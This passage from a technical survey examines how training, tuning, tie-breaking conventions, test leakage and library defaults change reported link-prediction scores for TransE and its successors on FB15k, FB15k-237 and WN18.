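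The models' top-ten and first-place rates also fit this explanation. On FB15k, TransE had the correct answer in the top ten for 62.4% of questions but ranked it first for only 26.9%. RotatE's figures were 88.1% and 73.8%. When RotatE had the correct answer in the top ten, it usually ranked it first, while TransE usually ranked some wrong entities above it. Most of that contrast disappears on FB15k-237, where TransE's figures were 47.5% and 19.1% and RotatE's were 53.2% and 23.9%. RotatE was much better at ranking the correct answer first only where the training data contained the answer.

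On WN18, judged by top-ranked answers, 98 to 99% of the test triples on which the successors beat TransE have a reverse in training. These shares are higher than on FB15k, but 93% of all WN18 test triples have such a reverse. The successors were about five to eight times as likely to beat TransE on triples with a reverse as on triples without one, similar to the result on FB15k.

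## How much of the ranking came from training and tuning

Better training closes part of TransE's gap on FB15k. It also removes much of the evidence that DistMult and ComplEx fell behind TransE on FB15k-237. A 2017 paper that proposed no new scoring function gave the first sign that training could matter this much.

### DistMult retuned

In *Knowledge Base Completion*, Kadlec, Bajgar and Kleindienst trained DistMult on FB15k with new settings and reached an MRR of 0.798 and a Hits@10 of 89.3%. Yang and colleagues had reported 0.35 and 57.7% for the same scoring function. By Kadlec's count, the retuned DistMult beat 27 of 29 published models on Hits@10. On FB15k itself, only the 2016 model IRN did better, with 92.7%. RotatE, published two years after these DistMult results, reached an MRR of 0.797, no higher than DistMult's.

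Two other groups had already raised DistMult's MRR, to 0.555 and then 0.654. To raise it further, Kadlec and colleagues varied three settings: the length of the vectors, the number of false triples per true one, and the batch size, which is the number of training triples the model processes before it adjusts its vectors. The best run had 512 numbers per entity, 2,000 false triples per true one and a batch size of 2,048. Raising the batch size from 16 to 2,048 added 14.2 points to Hits@10, about 70% of ComplEx's lead over TransE in the ComplEx paper.

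Even after retuning, DistMult trailed ComplEx on WN18, where reversed triples are plausible wrong answers. Its MRR was 0.797 against 0.941 for ComplEx, although Kadlec and colleagues tried fewer settings on that dataset. They also left open whether tuning would help other models as much. Because they did not retrain TransE, their result casts more doubt on the ranking among its successors than on the successors' lead over TransE.

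### What a training recipe contains

The table, based on an overview by Ruffinelli and colleagues, shows how training methods changed along with the scoring functions. "Reciprocal relations" means that each relation has two vectors, one for predicting a missing tail and one for predicting a missing head.

| Paper | Loss | False triples | Optimizer | Reciprocal relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, 2013 | Margin | Sample | Plain gradient descent | No |
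| DistMult, 2014 | Margin | Sample | Adagrad | No |
| ComplEx, 2016 | Binary cross-entropy | Sample | Adagrad | No |
| DistMult retuned, 2017 | Cross-entropy | Sample | Adam | No |
| ConvE, 2017 | Binary cross-entropy | All entities | Adam | Yes |
| ComplEx retrained, 2018 | Cross-entropy | All entities | Adagrad | Yes |

A comparison of the published scores of TransE and ConvE therefore changes the scoring function and every column of this table at once.

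The losses differ in when they stop pushing. TransE's margin loss stops once the true triple is ahead by the margin, but cross-entropy, which Toutanova and Chen also used, keeps pushing up the right answer's probability. Suppose the right answer scores exactly 1 point above each of 2,000 wrong ones. A margin loss with a margin of 1 is then satisfied, but the right answer's probability is only e / (e + 2,000), or about 0.14%. It would need a lead of about 7.6 points to reach 50%. (Binary cross-entropy treats each triple as a separate yes-or-no question.)

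The number of false triples matters because most random ones are too easy for the model to learn from. If ten wrong entities on FB15k still score above the right answer, a single random replacement picks one of them about once in 1,500 draws. A set of 2,000 replacements includes at least one of them about 74% of the time.

Longer vectors give a model more room to store which entities belong together. This should help most on FB15k, where a model can answer most test questions by recalling training triples. Reciprocal relations add few parameters, since there are far fewer relations than entities. They can help when one direction of a relation is easier to predict than the other. Their drawback is that a triple no longer has a single score, because the scores for its two directions can differ.

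### Five models under one search

Ruffinelli and colleagues tested how much of the ranking on FB15k-237 remains when every model has access to the same training options. They put RESCAL, TransE, DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE into one framework, LibKGE, and searched over loss functions, ways of choosing false triples, optimizers, reciprocal relations, penalties on large vector entries, starting values and vector lengths of 128, 256 or 512.

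For each combination of loss and type of false triples, the search drew 30 settings spread evenly over the possible values. Four of the models could use seven combinations, which gave them about 200 settings each, but TransE could use only two and got 60. A second phase tried 20 more settings per model to refine the numerical values. The group then trained the best configuration five times and kept the run with the highest MRR on the validation set.

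The table compares the resulting test MRRs on FB15k-237 with the first published ones. TransE's first score, 0.294, comes from a 2018 paper on ConvKB, another neural model. The first scores for DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE come from Dettmers and colleagues.

| Model | First published | Retuned | Gain | Retuned lead over TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.294 | 0.313 | 0.019 | |
| DistMult | 0.241 | 0.343 | 0.102 | 0.030 |
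| ComplEx | 0.247 | 0.348 | 0.101 | 0.035 |
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.339 | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| RESCAL | 0.270 | 0.357 | 0.087 | 0.044 |

TransE led DistMult and ComplEx by about 0.05 in the first published scores but fell behind both after retuning. In the 2020 comparison, the OpenKE runs scored ComplEx at 0.249 and TransE at 0.288, which is about 0.1 below what ComplEx can reach but only 0.025 below what TransE can. TransE's lead in those runs therefore reflects OpenKE's settings for ComplEx more than ComplEx's scoring function.

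RESCAL, a 2011 model that the original TransE had beaten on FB15k, has the largest lead over TransE. Its score of 0.357 nearly equals the 0.358 published for TuckER in 2019. The three successors lead TransE by 0.026 to 0.035. Their scores are within 0.009 of each other, whereas their first published scores differed by up to 0.084.

The first phase of the search happened to pick the same settings for DistMult and ComplEx, which makes them unusually easy to compare. Their validation MRRs with those settings were 0.350 and 0.353, so ComplEx's ability to distinguish a triple from its reversal adds very little on this dataset.

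ConvE gained the least, perhaps because it depended less on tuning. Most settings gave mediocre scores for every model, but ConvE's median score on FB15k-237 was higher than any other model's. A group that tried only a few settings would probably have found ConvE best, even though the others could match it after a longer search.

### Which settings mattered

Ruffinelli and colleagues also report how much the best validation MRR drops when the chosen value for each setting is ruled out. Cross-entropy was the best loss for all five models. Without it, the best MRR on FB15k-237 fell by 0.071 for TransE, 0.038 for ComplEx, 0.031 for DistMult, 0.009 for RESCAL and 0.004 for ConvE. Without reciprocal relations, it fell by 0.095 for TransE but by only 0.003 each for DistMult and ComplEx.

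The next-best configuration usually differs in more than one setting, so these figures can't be attributed to one setting alone. TransE's figures are probably large because its search covered only 60 configurations, which leaves few good ones once a value is excluded. Its best vector length was 512, the largest allowed, and its best configuration had 2 false heads and 56 false tails per triple, compared with 557 and 367 for DistMult and ComplEx. The short search and these values suggest that TransE could score higher than 0.313.

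Sun and colleagues had in fact already reached 0.333 with TransE, in an appendix to the RotatE paper. They trained it with 1,000 numbers per entity and with their own method for choosing false triples, called self-adversarial sampling. Instead of counting all false triples equally, this method weights each one by

w = exp(α f(h′, r, t′)) / Σ exp(α f(h′, r, t′))

where the sum runs over the false triples sampled for the same true one. With α = 1, which they used on FB15k-237, a false triple that scores 3 points higher than another counts about 20 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on the mistakes the model is currently most likely to make.

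They tried TransE and RotatE with and without this weighting, under both a margin loss and the negative sampling loss, which separately compares each triple's distance with a fixed value.

| Loss | Weighted false triples | TransE | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sampling | Yes | 0.332 | 0.338 |
| Negative sampling | No | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Margin | Yes | 0.333 | 0.322 |
| Margin | No | 0.306 | 0.293 |

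TransE matches or beats RotatE in three of the four rows. The RotatE paper's main results show RotatE leading by 0.044, because they compare its MRR of 0.338 with the 0.294 that the ConvKB paper reported for TransE. With the same training the lead is 0.006, and between the best run of each model it is 0.005. This smaller lead is probably not due to chance, since RotatE's MRR varied by only about 0.001 between random seeds. However, RotatE's vectors are complex, so at the same nominal length it has twice as many numbers per entity as TransE. Turning off the weighting lowered each model's MRR by 0.027 to 0.041, several times the difference between them.

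The margin loss works as well as the other loss for TransE here, although Ruffinelli's search seemed to show that TransE depends heavily on cross-entropy. The most likely explanation is that a margin loss works poorly with few, equally weighted false triples but works well when training gives the hard ones more weight. Longer vectors also helped. Sun and colleagues' TransE, trained with a margin loss and weighted false triples, reached 0.298 with 50 numbers per entity and 0.333 with 1,000.

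In the same appendix, they say that their TransE outperformed all the state-of-the-art models on FB15k-237. It did beat the models in their table, but Lacroix, Usunier and Obozinski had already reported better results in *Canonical Tensor Decomposition for Knowledge Base Completion* (2018). They trained a very large ComplEx with cross-entropy over all entities, reciprocal relations and a penalty on the cubes of the vector entries. It reached an MRR of 0.370 and a Hits@10 of 56.0%. In 2020, Ruffinelli and colleagues could find no higher figures, and they put the vector lengths of such models at up to 4,000.

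Vector size does not seem to explain ComplEx's lead over TransE. The lead was 0.035 with vectors of at most 512 numbers and 0.037 between the large ComplEx and Sun's TransE. Each model scored about 0.02 higher in its larger version, though the training recipes also changed.

### Retrained scores on FB15k

Four sources give scores for a retrained TransE on FB15k itself, all far above the 0.380 in the ComplEx paper. Rossi and colleagues measured 0.628. The DGL-KE library's documentation, *Train Built-in Knowledge Graphs*, lists 0.672. LibKGE, whose developers later extended their search to FB15k, lists 0.676. Sun's group obtained the highest score, 0.735, with RotatE's training.

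The table compares these runs with early runs of TransE and ComplEx. It leaves out DGL-KE, which reported 0.757 for ComplEx on FB15k, 0.085 higher than for TransE.

| Training and source | Dataset | TransE | ComplEx | ComplEx's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: Trouillon and colleagues | FB15k | 0.380 | 0.692 | +0.312 |
| Early: ConvKB paper (TransE), Dettmers and colleagues (ComplEx) | FB15k-237 | 0.294 | 0.247 | −0.047 |
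| Later, same recipe: Sun and colleagues | FB15k | 0.735 | 0.780 | +0.045 |
| Later, same recipe: Sun and colleagues | FB15k-237 | 0.332 | 0.319 | −0.013 |
| Later, equal search: LibKGE | FB15k | 0.676 | 0.838 | +0.162 |
| Later, equal search: LibKGE | FB15k-237 | 0.313 | 0.348 | +0.035 |
| Later, separate settings: Rossi and colleagues | FB15k | 0.628 | 0.848 | +0.220 |
| Later, separate settings: Rossi and colleagues | FB15k-237 | 0.310 | 0.349 | +0.039 |

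Between 14% and 71% of ComplEx's original lead on FB15k remains, depending on the comparison. If we compare each model's best score from any row, the remaining lead is 0.113, or 36% of the original.

The figures from Rossi and colleagues compare models under the least similar conditions. On FB15k, their TransE had 150 dimensions and came from the AmpliGraph library, while their ComplEx had 2,000 and came from Lacroix's code. They used the settings published by each model's developers where these existed and otherwise tuned by hand, because a full search was too slow. TuckER alone had 3,750 possible combinations of settings. The results were uneven. SimplE, which extends DistMult to represent relations that hold in only one direction, scored 0.179 on FB15k-237, far below DistMult's 0.313.

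Sun's comparison trains all three models with the same recipe, which was designed for distance-based models. That recipe suits TransE and RotatE better than ComplEx, which scored 0.319 on FB15k-237 with it and 0.348 after a separate search for its settings. Because the models respond differently to the same settings, using equal settings doesn't compare them fairly.

LibKGE instead puts equal search effort into each model and allows each its own training recipe. This is closer to what someone choosing a model wants to know, so LibKGE's figures are the best single estimate. They leave about half of ComplEx's lead on FB15k. They still understate TransE somewhat, since it reached 0.735 elsewhere.

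### What equal tuning leaves of the FB15k gap

In LibKGE's results, the successors outperform TransE on both datasets, but by only about a fifth as much on FB15k-237 as on FB15k.

| Model | FB15k | Lead over TransE | FB15k-237 | Lead over TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.676 | | 0.313 | |
| DistMult | 0.841 | +0.165 | 0.343 | +0.030 |
| ComplEx | 0.838 | +0.162 | 0.348 | +0.035 |
| ConvE | 0.825 | +0.149 | 0.339 | +0.026 |
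| RotatE | 0.783 | +0.107 | 0.333 | +0.020 |
| RESCAL | 0.644 | −0.032 | 0.356 | +0.043 |

Careless training therefore explains only part of the shrinking margins, though it explains most of the reversal, at least for DistMult and ComplEx. RESCAL is the only model here that changes places with TransE, and it moves in the opposite direction, from last on FB15k to first on FB15k-237.

TransE's own drop is also larger when the model is trained well. In the 2020 comparison by Akrami and colleagues, TransE lost 26% of its MRR between the two datasets and RotatE lost 57%, which made it look as if TransE had hardly used the leak. In LibKGE's results, TransE loses 54% and the four successors lose 57 to 59%. A well-trained TransE evidently benefits from the leaked answers almost as much as its successors do, and the early versions benefited less because they fitted their training triples poorly. If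 ComplEx had also lost 54%, it would have led TransE by about 0.075 MRR on FB15k-237. More than half of the reduction in its lead therefore comes from the general fall in scores, and the rest comes from ComplEx's slightly steeper fall.

On FB15k, TransE still often ranks the right answer in the top ten but not first. Its Hits@10 in LibKGE is 87.5%, close to DistMult's 90.3% and ComplEx's 89.3%. But it ranks the right answer first for only 54.2% of questions, compared with 80.6% for DistMult and 80.7% for ComplEx. On FB15k-237, the gap in first-place answers is about 3 points. Tuning therefore seems to reduce this weakness but not eliminate it.

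Some of the weaknesses that researchers had attributed to TransE's geometry came largely from how it was trained. For relations with one head and many tails, the original TransE ranked the right tail in its top ten only 19.7% of the time. Sun and colleagues got 67.1% from the same scoring function, against 71.3% for RotatE and 82.3% for ComplEx. In their results, RotatE still leads TransE by 0.062 in MRR on FB15k. Weighted by the number of test triples, many-to-many relations account for about 84% of that lead, somewhat more than their 75% share of the test set. The gap is widest for one-to-one relations, with an MRR of 0.70 for TransE and about 0.88 for RotatE, although these relations should suit TransE best. They have only 832 test triples, so they hardly affect the total.

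### The cost of a fair comparison

In *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) reimplemented 21 models, up from Ruffinelli's five, and compared them on four datasets. The experiments took 24,804 GPU hours. They could reproduce some published results with the published settings, others only with different settings, and some not at all. They concluded that a model's performance depends on the combination of scoring function, training approach, loss function and use of reciprocal relations, and that several architectures can compete with the best when configured carefully.

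Reusing another model's settings takes less computation but is unreliable. Kochsiek, Niesel and Gemulla (2022) warn in *Start Small, Think Big* that the best configuration for one model may perform badly for another, and that good settings generally don't carry over between datasets. A group that tunes its new model but gives the older ones whatever settings are at hand will therefore tend to overstate its improvement, even if it runs all the models itself.

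Their remedy, a search method called GraSH, starts with 64 settings and trains each for an eighth of the usual time on an eighth of the triples. It then trains the best 16 for a quarter of the time on a quarter of the triples, and the best 4 of those for half the time on half the triples. Each round takes as much computation as one full training run, so the whole search takes as much as three. On Wikidata5M, a graph with 4.8 million entities, LibKGE lists an MRR of 0.300 for ComplEx with GraSH and 0.301 with a random search that took about three times as much training. Limited computing power is now a weak reason for leaving a baseline untuned, particularly on a graph as small as FB15k-237.

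### Library defaults in 2026

Many users never search for good settings and rely on the defaults in a software library. *KGATE* (October 2026) tested how closely seven libraries agree when given the same instructions for training TransE on FB15k-237. The instructions were to use 256 numbers per entity, a margin loss, 100 passes through the data and, where the library allowed a choice, 5 false triples per true one. The MRR was 0.242 in TorchKGE, 0.238 in PyTorch Geometric, 0.234 in KGATE, 0.155 in AmpliGraph, 0.087 in DGL-KE, 0.079 in PyKEEN and 0.059 in LibKGE.

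The range of 0.183 is about five times ComplEx's lead over TransE under equal tuning. The three libraries with similar scores are not independent, since KGATE builds on the other two. The shared settings were poor for some libraries, so a low score doesn't mean that a library is bad. LibKGE came last but reaches 0.313 with TransE after a hyperparameter search, and AmpliGraph's *Performance* page lists 0.31 for a TransE trained for 4,000 passes with 30 false triples. A short run also exaggerates the differences between libraries because models that learn more slowly have no time to catch up.

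Part of the disagreement comes from choices hidden in the code. Yang and colleagues wrote that they rescaled DistMult's entity vectors to length 1 after every training step, but they did not release their code. According to *KGATE*, TorchKGE now rescales them once per pass through the training data, PyKEEN does so with a different measure of length, and three other libraries do not rescale them at all. Users often cannot change this without editing the library.

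These choices affect the predictions as well as the scores. On a biomedical graph, the KGATE group used six libraries to predict which genes' proteins interact with those of ten sampled genes, with the same model and, as far as possible, the same settings. They compared the top-ten lists using the Jaccard index, the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. It averaged 0.29 for the most similar pair of libraries, equivalent to four or five shared answers out of ten, and 0.053 for the least similar pairs, or one shared answer.

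The KGATE paper cites Prieto and Garrido-Merchán's *Default Machine Learning Hyperparameters Do Not Provide Informative Initialization for Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a study of machine learning in general that found no evidence that library defaults point a search towards better settings. Defaults carry a more specific risk for knowledge graph models. KGATE configures each model by default as in its original paper, so a comparison of TransE with ConvE on those defaults may partly reflect changes in training practice between 2013 and 2017.

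The 2026 results support the older finding that training can change a score more than the scoring function does. They also make it hard to trust any small lead over TransE when the two scores come from different libraries. They do not change the ranking under equal tuning, because the KGATE benchmark on FB15k-237 covers only TransE.

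## False gains and remaining flaws on FB15k-237

FB15k-237 removed the inverse pairs, but scores were soon inflated again. In 2018 and 2019, three neural models seemed to perform much better than ConvE, which had an MRR of 0.325 on the dataset. Their published MRRs were 0.396 for ConvKB, 0.518 for KBAT and 0.523 for CapsE. These gains came from errors in the code that trained or evaluated the models.

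### Three scores that did not hold up

In *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods*, Sun, Vashishth and colleagues (2019) noticed that some gains on FB15k-237 did not carry over to WN18RR. RotatE had improved on ConvE by 4% on FB15k-237 and 11% on WN18RR, and TuckER by 10% and 9%. ConvKB was 22% ahead of ConvE on FB15k-237 but 42% behind it on WN18RR. (Zhiqing Sun, the first author, also led the work on RotatE.) The group reran all six models with their developers' code and settings, placing the correct answer at random among any candidates with the same score and fixing a bug in KBAT. The table gives MRRs.

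| Model | WN18RR, published | FB15k-237, published | FB15k-237, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.430 | 0.325 | 0.324 |
| RotatE | 0.476 | 0.338 | 0.336 |
| TuckER | 0.470 | 0.358 | 0.353 |
| ConvKB | 0.248 | 0.396 | 0.243 |
| CapsE | 0.415 | 0.523 | 0.150 |
| KBAT | 0.440 | 0.518 | 0.157 |

The corrected scores put all three models below both TransE and ConvE. The ConvKB paper reported an MRR of 0.294 for TransE, so ConvKB's apparent lead of 0.102 becomes a deficit of 0.051. The corrected scores may be somewhat too low, because the developers probably chose their settings using the faulty evaluation, and a new search might find better ones. A fourth model, TransGate, had a similar pattern of published scores (0.404 on FB15k-237 and 0.409 on WN18RR), but its code was not public, so the group could not check it.

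The fault in ConvKB and CapsE was that they gave many candidates exactly the same score. Both networks include a step that replaces every negative number with zero. On correct triples from FB15k-237, this step zeroed 87.3% of the values in ConvKB and 92.2% in CapsE, compared with about 41.1% in ConvE. With so few values left to distinguish them, many candidates tied. On average, 125 candidates tied with the correct answer in ConvKB, 197 in CapsE and 0.002 in ConvE. For one test question, 8,520 of the 14,541 candidates tied with it. The original evaluations of ConvKB and CapsE ranked the correct answer ahead of every candidate it tied with.

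KBAT, introduced in *Learning Attention-based Embeddings for Relation Prediction in Knowledge Graphs* (Nathani, Chauhan and colleagues, 2019), started from vectors learned by TransE, refined them with a network that combines information from neighbouring entities, and scored triples with a final stage like ConvKB. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues found a different problem here, which was that test triples had leaked into training through the choice of false triples. The likely mechanism is a check meant to stop true triples from being used as false ones. If that check also covers the test set, training can mark almost any wrong answer to a test question as false, but never the right one. The model can then learn to prefer answers it has not seen marked false.

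Once the group fixed the leak, KBAT scored 0.157 however they broke ties, well below TransE, which had supplied its starting vectors. This was test leakage in the sense used for FB15k, but it came from the code, so cleaning the dataset could not have prevented it.

### What a tie is worth

The filtered rank defined at the start counts only the candidates that score strictly higher than the correct answer. That is harmless when ties are rare, but it gives the correct answer the best possible place in any tie. Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction Methods*, call this the optimistic rank. Suppose 100 candidates, one of them the correct answer, share the highest score. The credit towards MRR depends entirely on the convention:

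- **Correct answer first (optimistic):** rank 1, worth 1.
- **Correct answer last (pessimistic):** rank 100, worth 0.01.
- **Random order:** worth (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) / 100 = 0.052 on average.
- **Middle of the tie (realistic):** rank 50.5, worth 0.020.

A model that gives every triple the same score gets a perfect MRR of 1 under the optimistic convention, but 0.0007 if ties among the roughly 14,500 candidates are broken at random.

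The choice of tie-breaking convention accounts for nearly all the false gains of ConvKB and CapsE. With the correct answer placed first among tied candidates, the rerun gave MRRs of 0.407 for ConvKB and 0.511 for CapsE, close to the published scores. With it placed last, they fell to 0.130 and 0.134. The scores of ConvE, RotatE and TuckER did not change with the convention. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues did not test TransE, but its scores are distances between vectors of real numbers, so exact ties should be rare there too.

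CapsE and ConvKB scores were not inflated in the same way on WN18RR, for different reasons. CapsE had few ties there, though it had an unfair advantage because it started from word vectors already trained on text. ConvKB had many ties, but mostly on questions where it already ranked the answer badly. Ordering ties randomly instead of optimistically doubled its mean rank, from 1,696 to 3,433, but lowered its MRR only from 0.251 to 0.249.

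Papers rarely mention how they break ties, so Berrendorf and colleagues looked at published code for link prediction and for entity alignment, the related task of matching entities across two graphs. They cite eight works whose code uses the optimistic rank and two that use the pessimistic one. In another fourteen, the order of tied entries depends on the sorting routine and the order in which the program computed the scores. Three use the middle of the tie, which Berrendorf's group recommends because it is fair and always gives the same result. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues break ties randomly, which is also fair and gave nearly identical scores across their five runs with different random seeds. The two fair conventions still give different results on a large tie (0.052 and 0.020 above), so a paper has to state which one it used.

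### Cities and months

Some questions in FB15k-237 have answers that hardly need predicting. Freebase records, through a mediator node, that Tokyo has an average low of 34 degrees Fahrenheit in January. The concatenated triple keeps only the link between Tokyo and January, under the relation "climate". Every city has a climate in every month, so the relation links all cities to all months. Akrami and colleagues call this a Cartesian product relation. They point out that it would be useful to predict the temperature, but not that Tokyo has a climate in January.

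To detect such relations, they divide the number of triples by the number of possible pairs:

density = triples / (distinct heads × distinct tails)

A relation counts as a Cartesian product if its density exceeds 0.8. Ten cities and twelve months make 120 possible pairs, for example, so 100 triples would give a density of 0.83. FB15k has 142 such relations, with 13,038 triples, or about 2% of the dataset. Around 60% of these relations exist because mediator nodes were removed.

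A simple rule can complete a known Cartesian product relation by predicting every missing pair. On nine such relations in FB15k, the rule reached a Hits@10 of 98.3% and TransE reached 96.3%. By MRR, the rule was ahead on five of the nine, TransE on three, and they tied on one. The rule had a large advantage on the relation between video games and their gameplay modes, where its MRR was 0.80 and TransE's was 0.42.

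Cartesian product relations survived the cleaning because Toutanova and Chen compared relations with one another, and a Cartesian product relation is easy to predict without reference to any other relation. The direct-link filter does not catch them either, because a city and a month usually have no other link. Akrami and colleagues found three Cartesian product relations among the twelve FB15k-237 relations on which ConvE had its highest MRR.

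| Relation | Triples | TransE | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | RotatE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic Games and medals | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Foods and nutrients | 105 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Destinations and months | 60 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The MRR near 1 on these three relations is far above the best model's average of about 0.36 on the whole dataset. The relations account for only 181 of the 20,466 test triples, so they can add less than 0.01 to a model's overall MRR. TransE does at least as well on them as any of the other four models, so they give its successors no advantage.

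### True answers that count as errors

Even filtered metrics count a true answer as an error if the dataset lacks it. They therefore penalise models for finding missing facts, which is the purpose of the task.

Shirvani-Mahdavi, Akrami and Li (2025) estimated the size of this penalty in *On Large-Scale Evaluation of Embedding Models for Knowledge Graph Completion*. They used the two versions of the full Freebase that have no inverse triples, one with concatenated relations and one with mediator nodes. They trained four models on a random 10% of the triples from each version, then evaluated every model twice on the same test questions. The first time, they filtered out only the true answers in the sample. The second time, they filtered out all the true answers in the full version.

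With the fuller filter, MRR rose by 3.9% to 7.0% of its original value. In the version with concatenated relations, TransE went from 0.73 to 0.77, DistMult from 0.68 to 0.72, and ComplEx and RotatE both from 0.69 to 0.73. The gains were similar enough that the order didn't change, with TransE ahead each time. The real penalty for missing facts is larger, because Freebase is far from complete, and nobody can measure it fully without knowing all of those facts. It could also vary more between models on another dataset. Still, a correction of a few percent would not explain why MRRs on FB15k-237 stay below 0.4.

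### Frequent entities

*Knowledge Graph Embeddings: Are Relation-Learning Models Learning Relations?* (Rossi and Matinata, 2020) reports that fewer than 15% of the entities in the usual datasets cover more than 80% of the facts. In FB15k, the United States appears in about 2% of all triples and is the answer to the vast majority of test questions about nationality. A model that returns the United States for every person would therefore do well on nationality without having learned how to infer it.

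To see how much this matters, they trained TransE and DistMult on FB15k and compared accuracy with the number of training triples in which each entity appears. Both models generally predicted frequent entities better. DistMult did better than TransE on rare entities, and TransE did better on the few most frequent ones. Their overall Hits@10, which averages over all questions, doesn't show this difference because it was nearly the same for both (74.0% and 75.7%).

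They also found that 24.1% of the entities supplied 80% of TransE's top-ten hits, and 28.5% supplied 80% of DistMult's. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because frequent entities appear in more test questions, so even a model equally accurate on every entity would get most of its hits from a minority of them.

When Rossi and Matinata deleted the 100 most frequent entities from both the training and test data and retrained TransE, its Hits@10 rose from 75.7% to 80.6%. They suggest that these entities take up so much of the vector space that they push others into worse positions. They also offer the simpler explanation that deleting an entity removes the hard questions about its many neighbours. For example, finding a particular city from the United States is much harder than finding the United States from the city.

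The experiments used default settings and measured the skew on FB15k and WN18, not on FB15k-237. For the cleaned dataset, the best evidence is Toutanova and Chen's model that ranks answers only by how common they are. Its MRR of 0.235 is only about 0.08 below that of a tuned TransE. Frequency does not explain all of a good model's score on FB15k-237, but a model can score fairly high using frequency alone.

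Rare entities can also make test triples unpredictable, if the training set contains nothing to tell two of them apart. Suppose two films each have one training triple, linking them to the same studio by the same relation, and their different directors appear only in the test set. A model could only guess which film belongs to which director. Suchorab, Wojnicki and Bielecki (2026), in *Estimating Data Split Error for Training Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, searched ten datasets for test triples with this defect and re-evaluated twelve models, including TransE, without them. FB15k-237 had only 23, and removing them changed the average MRR by 0.00016, so this flaw does not matter for comparisons on that dataset. On WN18RR, where many entities have very few links, the average MRR rose by 0.019.

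### Ranking pairs instead of entities

Every link prediction question reveals that it has an answer in the dataset. For example, a model is asked who directed *A Room with a View* only because the dataset lists a director for the film. Someone completing a knowledge graph doesn't know in advance which questions have answers. Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed entity-pair ranking in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion*. For each relation, the model scores every possible pair of entities, about 210 million on FB15k-237. The evaluator drops the pairs already in the training and validation sets and counts how many test triples are among the 100 highest-scoring pairs that remain.

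Pair ranking exposes errors that ordinary ranking never tests for. DistMult gives a triple and its reversal the same score, which rarely hurts its results in ordinary ranking. In pair ranking, however, (Herbert Simon, nominated for, Nobel Prize) and its nonsensical reversal are both candidates for the same 100 places.

Wang's group trained five embedding models and compared them with RuleN, a system that learns weighted rules from the training data. The pair columns show Hits@100, the percentage of test triples ranked in the top 100, averaged over relations with more weight for those with more test triples. The last column shows the results of repeating the FB15k-237 test after removing pairs whose types do not fit the relation.

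| Model | FB15k, MRR | FB15k, pairs | FB15k-237, MRR | FB15k-237, pairs | FB15k-237, pairs of fitting types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.500 | 36.3% | 0.290 | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| DistMult | 0.660 | 10.4% | 0.270 | 4.2% | 18.1% |
| ComplEx | 0.700 | 48.6% | 0.280 | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| ANALOGY | 0.700 | 34.8% | 0.270 | 14.3% | 20.9% |
| RESCAL | 0.464 | 30.3% | 0.270 | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| RuleN | 0.805 | 83.7% | 0.260 | 15.8% | 15.8% |

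The order changes in TransE's favour. On FB15k, DistMult's lead of 0.16 in MRR becomes a deficit of 26 percentage points, and TransE also passes ANALOGY. On FB15k-237, TransE comes first, slightly ahead of ComplEx and the rules. RuleN's large lead on FB15k presumably comes from the inverse pairs, since it disappears on the cleaned dataset.

Much of this reordering comes from type errors. DistMult gains the most from the type filter because about 85% of the relations in FB15k-237 link entities of different types, and DistMult ranks reversed, nonsensical triples near the top for each of these. With the filter, the five embedding models are within four points of each other, and ComplEx is barely ahead of TransE. DistMult's collapse is a real defect, but a curator could easily work around it by applying the same filter, because Freebase records types.

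Pair ranking also confirms that TransE has trouble with symmetric relations. On WN18, none of TransE's 100 highest-scoring pairs for "derivationally related form" was a test triple, while all 100 of DistMult's were. TransE's vector for that relation had a length of 0.1, compared with an average of 1.4 for the other relations, so TransE gives any word paired with itself a score close to the maximum.

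Missing facts could distort pair ranking more than ordinary ranking because pair ranking involves many more candidates. Wang and colleagues checked this on five WN18 relations by also accepting predictions that followed from the known facts by symmetry or transitivity. For "hypernymy", this raised TransE's correct predictions from 5 to 33 out of 100, the largest increase for any model on that relation. ComplEx already had 99 correct before the change.

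The models were not at their best in these experiments. Wang's group used vectors of at most 200 numbers and six false triples per true one, and their MRRs on FB15k-237 are below those from the later searches with LibKGE. They did not test RotatE or TuckER, nor ConvE, whose design did not allow pair ranking. The results show that the order of the models depends on the protocol, but not how the best version of each successor would rank.

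### Deciding whether a triple is true

Completing a knowledge graph means accepting or rejecting each new fact, which a ranking alone does not do. In triple classification, the evaluator sets a threshold for each relation, and the model accepts any triple that scores above it. Pezeshkpour, Tian and Singh (2020), in *Revisiting Evaluation of Knowledge Base Completion Models*, compared this test with ranking for DistMult, RotatE and TuckER, but not TransE. They made easy false triples by replacing the head or tail with a random entity, and hard ones by replacing it with the highest-scoring entity of a different type from the correct one. The difference in type keeps the hard triples false even though the model scores them highly.

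| Model | FB15k-237, MRR | Accuracy, easy false triples | Accuracy, hard false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.295 | 95.2% | 47.6% |
| RotatE | 0.331 | 94.4% | 49.1% |
| TuckER | 0.342 | 77.6% | 57.4% |

Accuracy on the easy triples ranks the models in the reverse of their MRR order, while accuracy on the hard triples ranks them in the same order as MRR. DistMult and RotatE scored slightly below the 50% expected by chance on the hard triples, probably because thresholds suited to random false triples are too low for well-chosen ones. Accuracy on this kind of test therefore depends as much on the false triples as on the model.

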